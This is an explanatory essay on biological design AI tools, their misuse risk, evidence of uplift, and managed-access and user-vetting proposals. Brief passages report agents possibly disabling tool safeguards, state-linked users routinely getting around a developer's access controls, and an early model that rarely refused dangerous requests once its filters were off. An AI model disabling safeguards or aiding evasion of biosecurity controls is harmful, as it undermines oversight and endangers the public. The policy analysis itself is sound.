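# Access to and control of biological design AI tools, and the risk of misuse

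## What biological design tools are and who might misuse them

Biological design tools are AI systems that learn mainly from biological data, such as the sequences and shapes of proteins, and then predict how a biological molecule will behave or propose a new one. Biologists use them to look for drugs and design vaccines. Anyone can download most existing tools. Because some of the same abilities could help someone make a biological weapon, people disagree about whether the strongest tools should also be available to download, or whether their makers should keep them and decide who can use them.

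A detergent manufacturer might want an enzyme that breaks down food stains, survives a hot wash and is cheap to produce. An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and that shape largely determines what the protein can do. Natural proteins are made from twenty standard amino acids, so a chain of 100 has 20^100, or roughly 10^130, possible sequences, and a laboratory could test only a tiny fraction of them. A design tool proposes candidate sequences, another tool predicts which will fold properly, and the laboratory makes a few dozen and tests them on stained fabric.

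Many of the candidates will fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of research on AI risks, says this is normal for AI-generated designs, but that the work still speeds up overall because testing a machine's shortlist is much faster than inventing candidates by hand. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, a survey of the field for the winter of 2025–2026, notes that some tools now accept requests in plain language and that the enzymes they generate do not always work.

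A general-purpose model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, learns largely from human writing and handles many subjects, including biology. Asked about the detergent, it can explain how enzymes work, summarise the literature and suggest an experiment. This difference from design tools affects safety testing, according to Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a 2024 essay for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Testers mostly check whether a chatbot will give an amateur knowledge that experts already have. With a design tool, they may have to find out whether it can produce dangerous knowledge that nobody has yet, and checking the answer could itself require a dangerous experiment.

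The two kinds of system also differ in who builds them. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) compares GPT-4, which reportedly cost about $63 million to train, with a popular protein-folding tool that anyone could have trained for about $10,000 of rented computing. Some biological models have grown a great deal since, but the field still has many developers. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of more than 1,100 biological tools released since 2019. University laboratories and start-ups in many countries build these tools, and they usually publish everything. A government can meet with all the makers of the leading chatbots at once, but it could hardly do the same with the makers of biological tools.

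### Code, training data and weights

Building a design tool takes code and training data, and it produces weights. The code is the instructions for constructing, training and running the model. The training data are the sequences, structures and laboratory measurements the model learns from. The weights are the numbers the model has learned by the end of training, and they encode whatever ability it has.

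Weights therefore give the most immediate control. A person who has them, along with the fairly simple code that runs them, can use the tool unmonitored on a private computer, train it further on other data, and remove the developer's safeguards. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model, and the decision to release it is irreversible. Hosting websites can take the model down, which deters casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that nobody can recall the copies people have already made. The developer also can't force anyone to install a corrected version.

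To get a working copy of a tool from its code without the weights, somebody has to find suitable data, pay for the computing and repeat the training. Almost nobody can afford to do this for a leading chatbot, but far more people can for a tool that costs as much as a used car. Withholding such a tool's weights therefore gives little protection if the developer publishes the code and the data. Weights give control of one tool, while a rare set of measurements affects what every later tool can learn. Some developers now also hold back parts of their method or data. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test of how well that protects a tool when AI can help to reconstruct it.

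A developer who wants to stay in control can keep the tool on its own computers and offer hosted access, where users send in requests and get results back. The developer can then check who the users are, watch for worrying requests, fix a fault for everyone at once and cut off a user's access. But users have to send possibly confidential data to someone else's computers, and they can't take the model apart to study or adapt it, which matters most to researchers who could never afford to train their own. Many academic developers also don't have the staff to run such a service. And the developer loses this control if someone steals the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but it also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

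### Wider access to harm and greater worst-case harm

Much of the later debate starts from a distinction that Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, drew between language models, the kind of general-purpose model behind chatbots, and biological design tools. Language models mainly widen the circle of people who could do harm. Design tools mainly raise the worst harm that a skilled actor could do. (Some design tools treat a protein sequence as a kind of text and work much as a language model does inside. Sandbrink still counts them as design tools, because sequences are what they learn from and what they produce.)

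The case for the first half draws on two past weapons programs. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had a virologist with a doctorate on its staff, but its biological weapons still failed. Al-Qaeda assigned its biological weapons work to a food microbiologist who had to learn as he went. Both groups lacked expertise, including tacit knowledge, which people gain through laboratory work and which published protocols leave out. An AI assistant that answers questions and helps troubleshoot failed experiments could supply some of that knowledge. How much is uncertain, and Sandbrink leaves open whether instructions in words can ever be enough for someone with little laboratory experience.

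The second half is more of a forecast. Sandbrink reasons that better design tools could let a capable team go beyond what nature has produced and make agents worse than any known today, but adds that in 2023 the tools could design only proteins with fairly simple, single functions. In the argument as a whole, language models increase the harm that most actors could do while adding little to what the most capable could do, and design tools raise that upper limit. Together, they would let many less capable actors do harm that only the most capable could do before.

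Access restrictions work best against people of modest skill who act on opportunity, because such people can't get around them. A capable team may already have the tool for legitimate work, or know someone who does. If design tools mostly help capable people, restricting access mostly keeps out people who couldn't have used the tools anyway. Sandbrink accepts much of this and, for skilled actors, puts more faith in intelligence work, law enforcement and stronger norms against biological weapons. The paper still recommends exploring restricted access for some design tools, partly because language models would probably make them usable by people who lack the training.

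General-purpose models have started to operate biological design tools by working as agents, which can plan a task, keep track of their progress and use other software. In 2024 Halstead judged that scientific novices were unlikely to use biological tools successfully, because doing so took skill in both biology and programming, and general-purpose models were not yet good enough to make up the difference. Two years later Lee and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, tested seven language models as agents. When asked to choose the right tool for a named function, such as designing a protein, many scored around 80%, but all of them did worse when the same kind of choice was set in a realistic research scenario. The agents were then given two tools to operate. They often succeeded, but most could not do so every time, and the failures frequently came from mistakes in handling data or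 in working unsupervised. Closed models also refused many of the riskier requests.

These are only the first steps of working with a tool and are far from a dangerous result, but they do lower the barrier that Halstead described. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, concludes that agents may both bring design tools within reach of non-experts and help experts coordinate several tools in ways that would be hard by hand. There is little research on how much the overall danger grows when access becomes easier, and experts disagree about whether AI does more for beginners or for people who already know what they are doing.

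Judging a design tool by itself therefore seems potentially misleading, because its risk depends on what else the user has. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) records a similar view from a roundtable of more than fifty experts in Washington. The participants used "diffusion" and "amplification" for roughly Sandbrink's two effects, and stressed evaluating whole systems over any single model.

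### Who might misuse a tool

A lone individual who intends harm usually lacks training, equipment, materials and colleagues, and AI can make up for only some of the missing training. Identity checks and refusals also stop this person more reliably than anyone else on the list.

Small groups can pool money and recruit a scientist or two, but they struggle to find competent recruits and keep them committed and silent for a long time. Past attempts have come mostly from tightly run groups with one ideology, such as religious cults, rather than looser movements. Sandbrink worries that laboratory automation could reduce the number of people needed, since a smaller team is easier to hold together and hide. Very few groups have ever wanted indiscriminate mass death, which is reassuring but not a result of any access policy.

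Insiders, who work legitimately in a laboratory, company or agency, already have the skills, the equipment and real credentials, so an access check will let them through. They mostly lack privacy, because they have supervisors and colleagues and leave records. Monitoring how people use a tool therefore offers more protection against insiders than checking who they are.

Companies and university laboratories build the tools and hold the weights, the data and the equipment. Few have any reason to want a weapon, but they still add to the risk of misuse because somebody could steal from them, they might serve a malicious customer, and their scientists may publish well-intentioned work that others can misuse. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* adds a group at the margins of the system whose intent is harmless or unclear: hobbyists, newcomers and laboratories too poor to have proper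 safety staff. This group is more likely to cause an accident than to do deliberate harm.

States can pay for scientists and laboratories and keep a programme going for years. Moulange and colleagues expected misuse to come first from well-resourced and technically competent actors, such as people in state-sponsored weapons programmes or existing research facilities. But states have not had a biological weapon worth having. The United States left the ones it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans, in part because they might have harmed friendly troops. Iraq never used its own, probably because it doubted their effect and feared retaliation. An international treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, also forbids them. Sandbrink worries that design tools might make such weapons more predictable, which would remove one of the practical reasons for restraint. A company's rules about who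 may log in would do little to prevent this, because states can train design tools of their own.

### From a design to a weapon

Most of the work of making a biological weapon comes after the design. People need a laboratory, materials and practical skill to make the design work outside the computer, then they have to produce and deliver the weapon, and they must avoid notice throughout. Well-funded programmes have failed at these stages, and repeated rounds of testing leave traces that suppliers or intelligence services may detect. According to the Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, the physical obstacles still matter but are weakening. The experts at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable warned against overconfidence in either direction, because an impressive output from a model may never work in a laboratory and today's obstacles may not last.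 They considered limits on models and access necessary but insufficient, and also wanted checks by the firms that make DNA to order, early detection of outbreaks and a prepared medical response.

Access to the tool is still the earliest control, and the one that developers can set by themselves. It also affects the scientists who design vaccines and treatments more directly than other controls do. Any decision about who should hold the strongest tools, and on what terms, has to weigh two risks. A dangerous ability may spread irreversibly if access is too wide, while overly narrow access slows medicine and leaves a few companies or governments with tools that nobody else can examine.

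## How much current tools add to the risk

The case for restricting a design tool depends largely on its uplift, meaning how much more a person or group can do with the tool than without it. An impressive tool may add very little if a skilled team already has another way to do the same job, or if the tool speeds up a step that was never the hard one. Researchers have looked for uplift by scoring published tools, asking expert committees, having beginners do laboratory work and having specialists work with an AI model. They have not measured how much more likely AI makes a serious biological attack, so every estimate of that is inferred from partial results, some much firmer than others.

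### Rating the tools

The broadest survey is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in September 2025. As Zakaria (2026) describes in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, the team found 1,131 tools and sorted them into eight categories, from protein engineering and vaccine design to the planning and automation of experiments. The team then gave 57 of the most advanced tools one score for abilities relevant to misuse and another for maturity and availability, and combined the two.

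The team rated 13 of the 57 tools (23%) red, meaning high concern, and recommended action on them. It rated another 15 (26%) amber, which called for case-by-case follow-up. The remaining 29 needed no immediate action. More than 60% of the red tools, or at least eight, were open source and so already beyond their developers' control.

That last figure shows that restrictions on new releases would come too late for many of the tools that worried the team. It doesn't show that developers are especially careless with dangerous tools. Availability is part of the score, so a tool that anyone can download is more likely to be rated red than an equally capable one that its developer keeps private, and most biological tools are open anyway.

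The 23% doesn't describe biological tools in general either, because the team chose the 57 tools for being advanced. More importantly, the index rates what a tool appears able to do and how easily someone could get it. It doesn't measure uplift, because nobody compared people who had the tool with people who didn't. It also doesn't assess whether anyone wants to misuse the tool or could carry out the laboratory work that follows. Zakaria presents the index as a way to decide which tools deserve deeper assessment, such as hands-on testing, and that seems a reasonable use.

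Outsiders also can't check the individual ratings. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index doesn't disclose which tools the team assessed, and it doesn't cover how well each country governs them. A public list of the most worrying tools could help people who want to misuse them, but secrecy leaves a developer who thinks a rating is wrong, or a scientist who thinks it is too lenient, with little evidence with which to challenge it.

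Any such list also goes out of date quickly. Most of the 57 tools had appeared within the 18 months before the research, and their developers worked in 24 countries. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a successor meant to stay current. The observatory will eventually search the web for new tools automatically and use a language model to sort them before experts review them. RAND will publish summaries and give trusted government users the detailed assessments. It is also developing a calculator that lets developers estimate the risk of their own tools, though it stresses that a result won't certify a tool as safe. Better ratings would matter because several proposals for managed access would use them to decide who may use which tools.

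### What the tools can design

A committee of the US National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body, examined what biological design tools add to the risk. Its report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), compares three harmful uses of increasing difficulty.

The easiest of the three tasks is designing a single molecule, such as a toxin. The committee found that existing tools could do this, but expected any resulting harm to stay local, because a toxin doesn't spread from person to person. Modifying an existing pathogen to make it more virulent is harder. Tools might predict some narrow features related to virulence, but virulence as a whole depends on many interacting parts and on evolutionary pressures, and the data were inadequate for modelling these. The hardest task is designing a virus from scratch. The committee found no tool that could do it and knew of no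 dataset that could train one. It judged that this ability, if developed, would increase the risk of an epidemic or pandemic more than any other advance it considered.

This conclusion rests largely on the shortage of suitable training data. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, learned from the experimentally measured structures of about 200,000 proteins, which scientists had collected in one public database. Apart from structures and genetic sequences, biology has few datasets as large or well organized. The committee therefore treated new datasets as an early sign of new abilities, and advised the US government to decide in advance which developments should prompt a new review.

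The committee concluded that the tools mostly help with generating ideas and designs. Making and testing a design was still slow physical work, which the tools didn't necessarily make easier. Automated laboratories might one day change this.

Researchers have since used generative models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. Zakaria notes that the resulting viruses killed *E. coli* in the laboratory, and BlueDot's *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* (2025) reports that there were 16 of them. The blanket claim that AI cannot design a working virus is therefore out of date. But the committee's main worry was a virus that causes disease and spreads among people, and success against bacteria doesn't show that a tool can predict either disease or spread in people. NTI's horizon scan for spring 2026 reports steady but incremental progress in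 biological tools over the preceding months.

### Beginners in a laboratory

The best experiment on human performance tested general-purpose models, not specialised design tools. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions, working alone on five tasks. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that is not known to cause disease.

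The researchers randomly assigned people to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block risky questions about biology. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), against 5 of the 76 with internet access but no AI (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant. Most of the other results slightly favoured AI. In the cell task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual cut-off for significance. The AI group also got further through the work and had more completions on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

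After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have hindered beginners mildly, made no difference, or more than doubled their chance of success.

The range is this wide because the work was much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI makes no difference, although the pooled estimate does count against a very large effect from those models on those participants.

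The trial is even weaker evidence about experts. Beginners often can't tell when an answer is wrong or work out what to ask next, and the models in the trial frequently made mistakes on the DNA task. A trained biologist would catch more of those mistakes and get more out of the correct answers. Many participants also made limited use of the models. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, the AI group came to think less of the help they got from AI, while the other group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

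The models in the trial are also old by now. GPT-5 came out midway through it, and the companies have released several generations since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, or of what happens when developers add specialised tools and easier interfaces.

In some ways, the work in the trial was easier than it would be in reality. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials. They did the tasks, some of them simplified, as separate exercises and didn't have to combine them into a single project. The trial measured beginners' progress in a few laboratory skills, and a weapons project would need much more than those.

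### Experts and the developers' own ratings

Anthropic and OpenAI now assign formal levels of biological and chemical risk to their general-purpose models. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the upper, CB-2, if it could substitute for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

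In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It made the same judgement about Claude Fable 5.1 in September, "with some uncertainty", and placed Claude Mythos 5.2 below CB-2 in November. These decisions are a little hard to compare because Anthropic revised its threshold for new weapons during the year, according to its August *Risk Report* (2026).

The November decision drew partly on an exercise in which specialists worked with the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages and one about rare-earth elements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within the 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission has yet scored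 above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and at computation, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

The tools appear to give experts real help, mostly by saving them time. The figures for time saved are less certain than they look, because they come from graders' estimates and participants' impressions, without a control group like the one Hong and colleagues used. Producing a plan faster is also not the same as replacing a rare expert, since the plan probably won't work.

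Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have changed it. Each model scores a bit higher than the last, and he doubts that this kind of test would reveal a sudden jump in advance. In an outside review of the same decision for Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR points out that Anthropic relies heavily on labor-intensive exercises and has added few automated tests, the most recent in May 2026. Slow and expensive tests are hard to repeat for each new model.

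The two main levels on OpenAI's scale are High, which corresponds roughly to Anthropic's lower threshold, and Critical, which is more serious. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models, released in November 2026, as High for biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of tests for the two levels.

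*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes some exploratory tests by OpenAI that come close to ordinary research. One uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, and the model has to predict whether each experiment will support a given hypothesis. In another, it has to invent new methods in computational biology. OpenAI measures creativity on these harmless problems because it thinks scientific creativity could lead towards threats that are hard to anticipate. How much danger a score indicates is still a matter of judgement.

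SecureBio, an outside group, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a highly capable model whose results had improved on some measures but not others, with no distinct jump in biological ability. SecureBio also found that when OpenAI switched off the separate filters that monitor the model, an early version rarely refused the requests in one test of dangerous help. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them, and the versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. A model's risk in practice therefore depends on its safeguards as well as its ability, but the official levels mainly describe ability.

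Companies set these levels for their own products, partly as a precaution. They have commercial reasons to be lenient but also reasons to be careful, since a High or CB-1 rating means admitting that the product could help someone make a weapon. Most biological design tools have no comparable ratings. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a warning from researchers at several universities that developers often release new biological models without even basic safety assessments.

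### Agents that operate design tools

There is little evidence on agents combined with design tools. Lee and colleagues showed that agents could often choose and run biological tools, though unreliably. They didn't test whether an agent could use the tools to design anything of value, and recommend studying that next. Turner describes an exploratory evaluation by Sequitur Research of how much of a laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself. The evaluation was run only in simulation and with harmless organisms.

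The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief draws on conversations with experts, and most of its claims about danger are forecasts. The Forum suggests that an agent could make a harmful project easier to manage by tracking tasks and adapting plans, even if the science stayed just as difficult. It also expects agents to help skilled people search through more designs, and it worries that harmful activity would be harder to notice and interrupt if agents did more of the work with less human supervision.

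The brief has more direct support for its point that developers can't rely on safeguards inside individual biological tools because an agent may ignore or disable them. It cites a RAND experiment from the same month. Developers would have to coordinate protections across the model, the agent software and the tool. The Forum's members build the general-purpose models, so they could add some of these protections themselves.

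Much of the needed research is still missing. The brief calls for tests of models and biological tools in combination, and for research into how an agent's autonomy changes who can use biological capabilities and how sophisticated those capabilities become.

### Sceptics and warnings

Sceptics have a good argument that a better design changes little if the hard part is the physical work that follows. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, notes that AI-generated designs may not be viable, and participants in Hong and colleagues' study mostly failed at the laboratory work with or without AI.

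In the trial, however, five people with almost no experience completed the core tasks in eight weeks using only the internet. They had a well-stocked laboratory and simplified exercises, so this is a long way from making a weapon, but it does suggest that laboratory skill is a weaker barrier than people sometimes assume. More than half of the internet group also completed the cell task, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher. The barrier is weaker still for state programmes and professional laboratories, which already have skilled staff.

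Sceptics also object that much of the alarm comes from opinion. Bettelheim and Owens cite a September 2026 survey of more than 100 national security experts, in which 70% thought that AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or would do so within two to three years. Because the question combines the present with the near future, the 70% figure doesn't show how many experts think AI has already increased the risk. Expert predictions in this field have also been wrong before. Before Hong and colleagues published their results, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish the core tasks. They overestimated both the effect of AI and how well people would do without it.

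Evidence from actual use is scarce and ambiguous. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases between December and August in which it had stopped people from using its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Two involved research that makes dangerous viruses more capable in order to study them. Anthropic said it saw the cases as a sign that state actors of concern were connected to significant research of this kind and routinely got around its access controls, but not as evidence of an imminent threat. The Congressional Research Service adds that the users were working scientists and that Anthropic did not claim they intended harm. The cases show demand for this kind of help and a weakness in the controls, but not that Claude enabled anything the scientists couldn't have done otherwise.

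The warnings can be justified without proof that an attack is likely, because a pandemic could kill so many people that even a small increase in its probability would matter. Developers also can't take back a tool after releasing it, so waiting for clear proof could mean waiting until restrictions no longer work. These are strong reasons to be careful with an unusually capable new tool. They are weaker reasons to restrict biological design tools in general, because even among the advanced tools in the Global Risk Index, about half needed no immediate action, and restrictions would certainly slow some useful research.

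The two sides disagree most about experts who have both design tools and capable AI agents, and the measurements are also poorest for this group. A randomised trial could compare equally skilled biologists working on a harmless design problem with and without that combination, and test their results in the laboratory. It would not measure intent, production at scale or delivery, but it would replace participants' impressions and graders' estimates with a direct comparison.

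## Matching access to risk and checking users

Under managed access, what a person may do with a tool depends on how dangerous the tool is and how much its developer knows about that person. The most detailed plan for biological design tools comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that also works on biological threats. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets out the plan and draws on interviews, a workshop and six case studies of organisations that had restricted access or considered doing so. Under the plan, a developer rates the tool's risk, decides whether to give users the whole model or host it, checks who the users are and monitors what they do. A developer who hosts the tool can also withdraw access from anyone who misuses it.

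Developers are not required to match access to risk or check users. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) lists the lack of any binding system for verifying who gets access to models as a gap in current regulation. No one has measured how much misuse the checks would prevent, so the case for them rests on reasoning and on experience with similar checks elsewhere.

### Rating the tool

The scale has four levels, from very low risk to high. Carter and Butchello's example of level 1 is a model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules. A level 4 model might be trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens, with its predictions confirmed by new laboratory data. The rating depends mainly on how useful a tool's abilities would be for misuse. A tool may also deserve a higher rating if its developers used new experimental data, if it can produce working designs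 unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many kinds of organisms.

One example at level 2 is a broad model trained on sequences from many forms of life, whose abilities nobody has yet tested in a laboratory. That rating could prove too low if tests a year later show that the model is better than expected, and by then the developer may have given the weights to hundreds of people. Carter and Butchello advise developers to revisit their ratings, but raising a rating doesn't recover weights that have already been shared.

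Developers normally rate their own tools, but few are well placed to do it. A full assessment needs people who know how weapons programmes work and where they tend to fail, and most developers don't have access to such people. Even the organisations in the case studies often judged risk ad hoc. Developers also have a reason to choose a low rating, because a high one means more work and fewer users. Carter and Butchello suggest the scoring rubric behind the Global Risk Index as a starting point. A month after they published, Yassif wrote that NTI would next define the risk tiers more clearly and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate managed access.

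### The whole model or hosted access

The developer then decides whether to provide the full model, meaning the code, training data and weights, or only hosted access.

| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may have hosted access |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
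| 4, high | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

Above level 1, hosting a tool lowers the required checks by one step, because the owner can monitor its use and keep its safeguards in place. A "legitimate" user is someone with a credible link to an institution or group that has a proper interest in such tools.

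When a developer gives users a full model, a licence sets out who else may have it. At level 2, users may pass the model on to other identifiable, legitimate users. At levels 3 and 4 they may not pass it on, and Carter and Butchello suggest that developers ask for a signature, since people tend to click through terms without reading them. Because a licence relies on users to keep to its terms, a developer who wants stronger protection can let them work with the weights inside a secure computing environment that prevents downloads. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for sensitive data, in which approved researchers work under continuous monitoring and staff can check what they take out.

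Hosting can also bring in users whom an open release would leave out. A biologist who can't program, or whose university can't afford the computing, gets little from downloadable weights but may be able to use a simple web page. This benefit depends on someone keeping the service cheap and easy to use.

### Two researchers and a gene-therapy model

Gene therapies often use an adeno-associated virus to carry a working gene into a patient's cells. Some patients are already immune to the virus, which can prevent the treatment from working. Carter and Butchello consider a model for designing versions of the virus that this immunity doesn't block, and place it at level 3. The ability is sensitive, but the model was trained on a single virus and is unlikely to work for others.

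Suppose two university researchers want to use the same biological design tool. One wants the weights so she can train the model further on her laboratory's own measurements. The other wants a few dozen candidate designs to test, so hosted access is enough for him.

The host runs an automatic check on the second researcher's email address or phone number and confirms that he belongs to the university. An institutional email address may be enough to confirm this. He doesn't have to show a passport or explain why he wants the designs.

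The first researcher must pass the same checks and several more. The developer confirms her identity more thoroughly, through a video call or government identification, and looks for evidence that she is a working scientist, such as publications or conference talks. She explains why she needs the weights, takes a training course on preventing misuse if there is one, and signs a licence that forbids her to share the model. She doesn't have to produce a grant or have a colleague confirm her plans, because those checks apply to the weights of level 4 tools. She may not need the weights at all, since some hosted services let users train a model on their own data without giving them the weights.

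Many of these checks come from companies that make DNA to order. For their riskiest orders, these companies often ask for more than the NTI framework does at any level, including signed approval from the customer's biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello think lighter checks are reasonable for a tool that produces only information, but they would add oversight for tools connected to laboratory robots.

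The checks on the second researcher are rather weak for a medium-risk tool. A university email address doesn't show what its owner intends, or even that the owner is the person using it. *BioTIER* (2026), which tests when AI models should refuse biological questions, lists shared credentials and the difficulty of verifying intent as obstacles to giving verified researchers wider access. Much of the protection in hosted access at level 3 therefore has to come from monitoring.

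### Checking people and filtering content

Carter and Butchello leave the checking to the developer or a hosting platform. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose giving much of it to universities and other research institutions. They borrow from anti-money-laundering rules, which require banks to confirm who their customers are (known as "know your customer" checks), turn away people on sanctions lists and look out for suspicious transactions.

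Feldman and colleagues want hosts to ask whether they have good reason to trust the person making a request, because a filter has to decide whether a design is dangerous, and current science can't reliably predict that for a new protein. A filter will therefore obstruct vaccine research if it is strict and miss dangerous designs if it is lenient.

A researcher would apply through her own institution, which would confirm her identity, consider what she wants the tool for and vouch for her. The tool's host would keep a list of institutions it trusts to vouch for users, with a higher standard for riskier tools. It would refuse anyone on government lists of sanctioned parties and terrorist organisations, and anyone convicted under laws against biological weapons. After admitting a user, it would screen the tool's outputs and look for patterns over time. Software could raise an alarm, but a person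 would decide whether to suspend a user.

So Feldman and colleagues keep the filter but change how the host uses it. If a researcher has said she is developing an influenza vaccine, a design that resembles part of a virus is unsurprising. But the same design is a reason to ask questions if the user claimed to be studying mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy. I think this is the best part of the proposal, because a reviewer can notice the mismatch without knowing how dangerous the design is. It supports combining identity checks with filters more than it supports choosing between them.

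There is less evidence that knowing the user works better on its own. Banks run such checks on a huge scale, but Feldman and colleagues give no figures for how much crime the checks prevent. Banks also have many past frauds to learn from, while known cases of people misusing design tools are very rare. Suppose a tool has 10,000 users, one of whom means harm, and the monitoring wrongly flags 1% of the others. Reviewers would then have to work through about 100 false alarms for at most one real case. A well-staffed platform could cope with that, but a small university laboratory probably couldn't.

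The proposal also depends on institutions being honest about their own staff. An institution that repeatedly vouched for problematic users, or ignored misconduct, could lose access for everyone who works there. Hosts would share lists of banned users and institutions so that those banned could not switch to another tool. These penalties give institutions a strong reason to vet people carefully, but also a reason to hide any problems they find. Hosts could make hiding problems less tempting by treating institutions leniently when they report them promptly.

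American rules on dangerous pathogens already divide responsibility in a similar way. The government decides which pathogens to regulate and who may not handle them, and laboratories control day-to-day access. For the riskiest design tools, Feldman and colleagues suggest the government might also vet individual researchers, though they expect this to be the hardest part to implement.

### Monitoring use and withdrawing access

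Some monitoring is simple. Several experts Carter and Butchello interviewed said even the number or pattern of a user's requests could reveal unusual activity, and a host could ask its heaviest users for further proof of identity. It could also flag requests that don't fit the tool's normal purpose. More sophisticated methods, such as AI agents that look for worrying patterns, still need a lot of development.

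A warning is useful only if someone knows how to respond to it. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on biological threats to the United States, recommends that developers set up procedures in advance, including human review, extra identity checks, temporary suspension and, where necessary, referral to the authorities.

If a review confirms misuse, a host can close the user's account, but a developer who has given the user the weights can only object to the breach of licence and perhaps sue.

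These controls can fail, as they did at UK Biobank, a charity that holds health information on more than 500,000 volunteers. Researchers need approval to use its data, their institutions sign a contract, and they work on a restricted cloud platform. In April 2026, according to UK Biobank's *A message to our participants*, the charity found data listed for sale on a Chinese consumer website owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank had made the data, which didn't include names, available to researchers at three academic institutions. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank heard that nobody had bought the data.

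UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) confirms that someone had taken the data off the platform in breach of the agreement. UK Biobank suspended the three institutions and the individuals involved. At the UK government's request, it also paused all further access until it had a technical way to prevent such downloads. Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026) reports that the pause blocked researchers in general from using the database.

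The checks at UK Biobank made it possible to identify the source and impose a penalty, but only after the data had left. The platform's main weakness was that users could take the data away, so hosting gave less control than it appeared to. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, conclude from the case that review before access isn't enough, and that institutions should stay accountable for what happens to the data afterwards. A design tool that returns only answers would expose less than a database does, but its host would still have to prevent users from copying the model.

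### Insiders, newcomers and governments

Identity checks will rarely stop insiders, because their credentials are real. If an insider requests the weights of a level 4 tool, the developer may contact a colleague about the project, and the colleague might notice that something is wrong. Monitoring might also detect work that doesn't match the stated purpose. But Feldman and colleagues accept that slow, careful misuse is hard to detect and that no access system fully solves the problem of insiders.

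Under the NTI table, the people with the best credentials are the most likely to receive the weights, and once they have them, nobody can monitor what they do. This is a good reason to keep the weights of level 4 tools in a secure environment, even when the applicant is a distinguished scientist.

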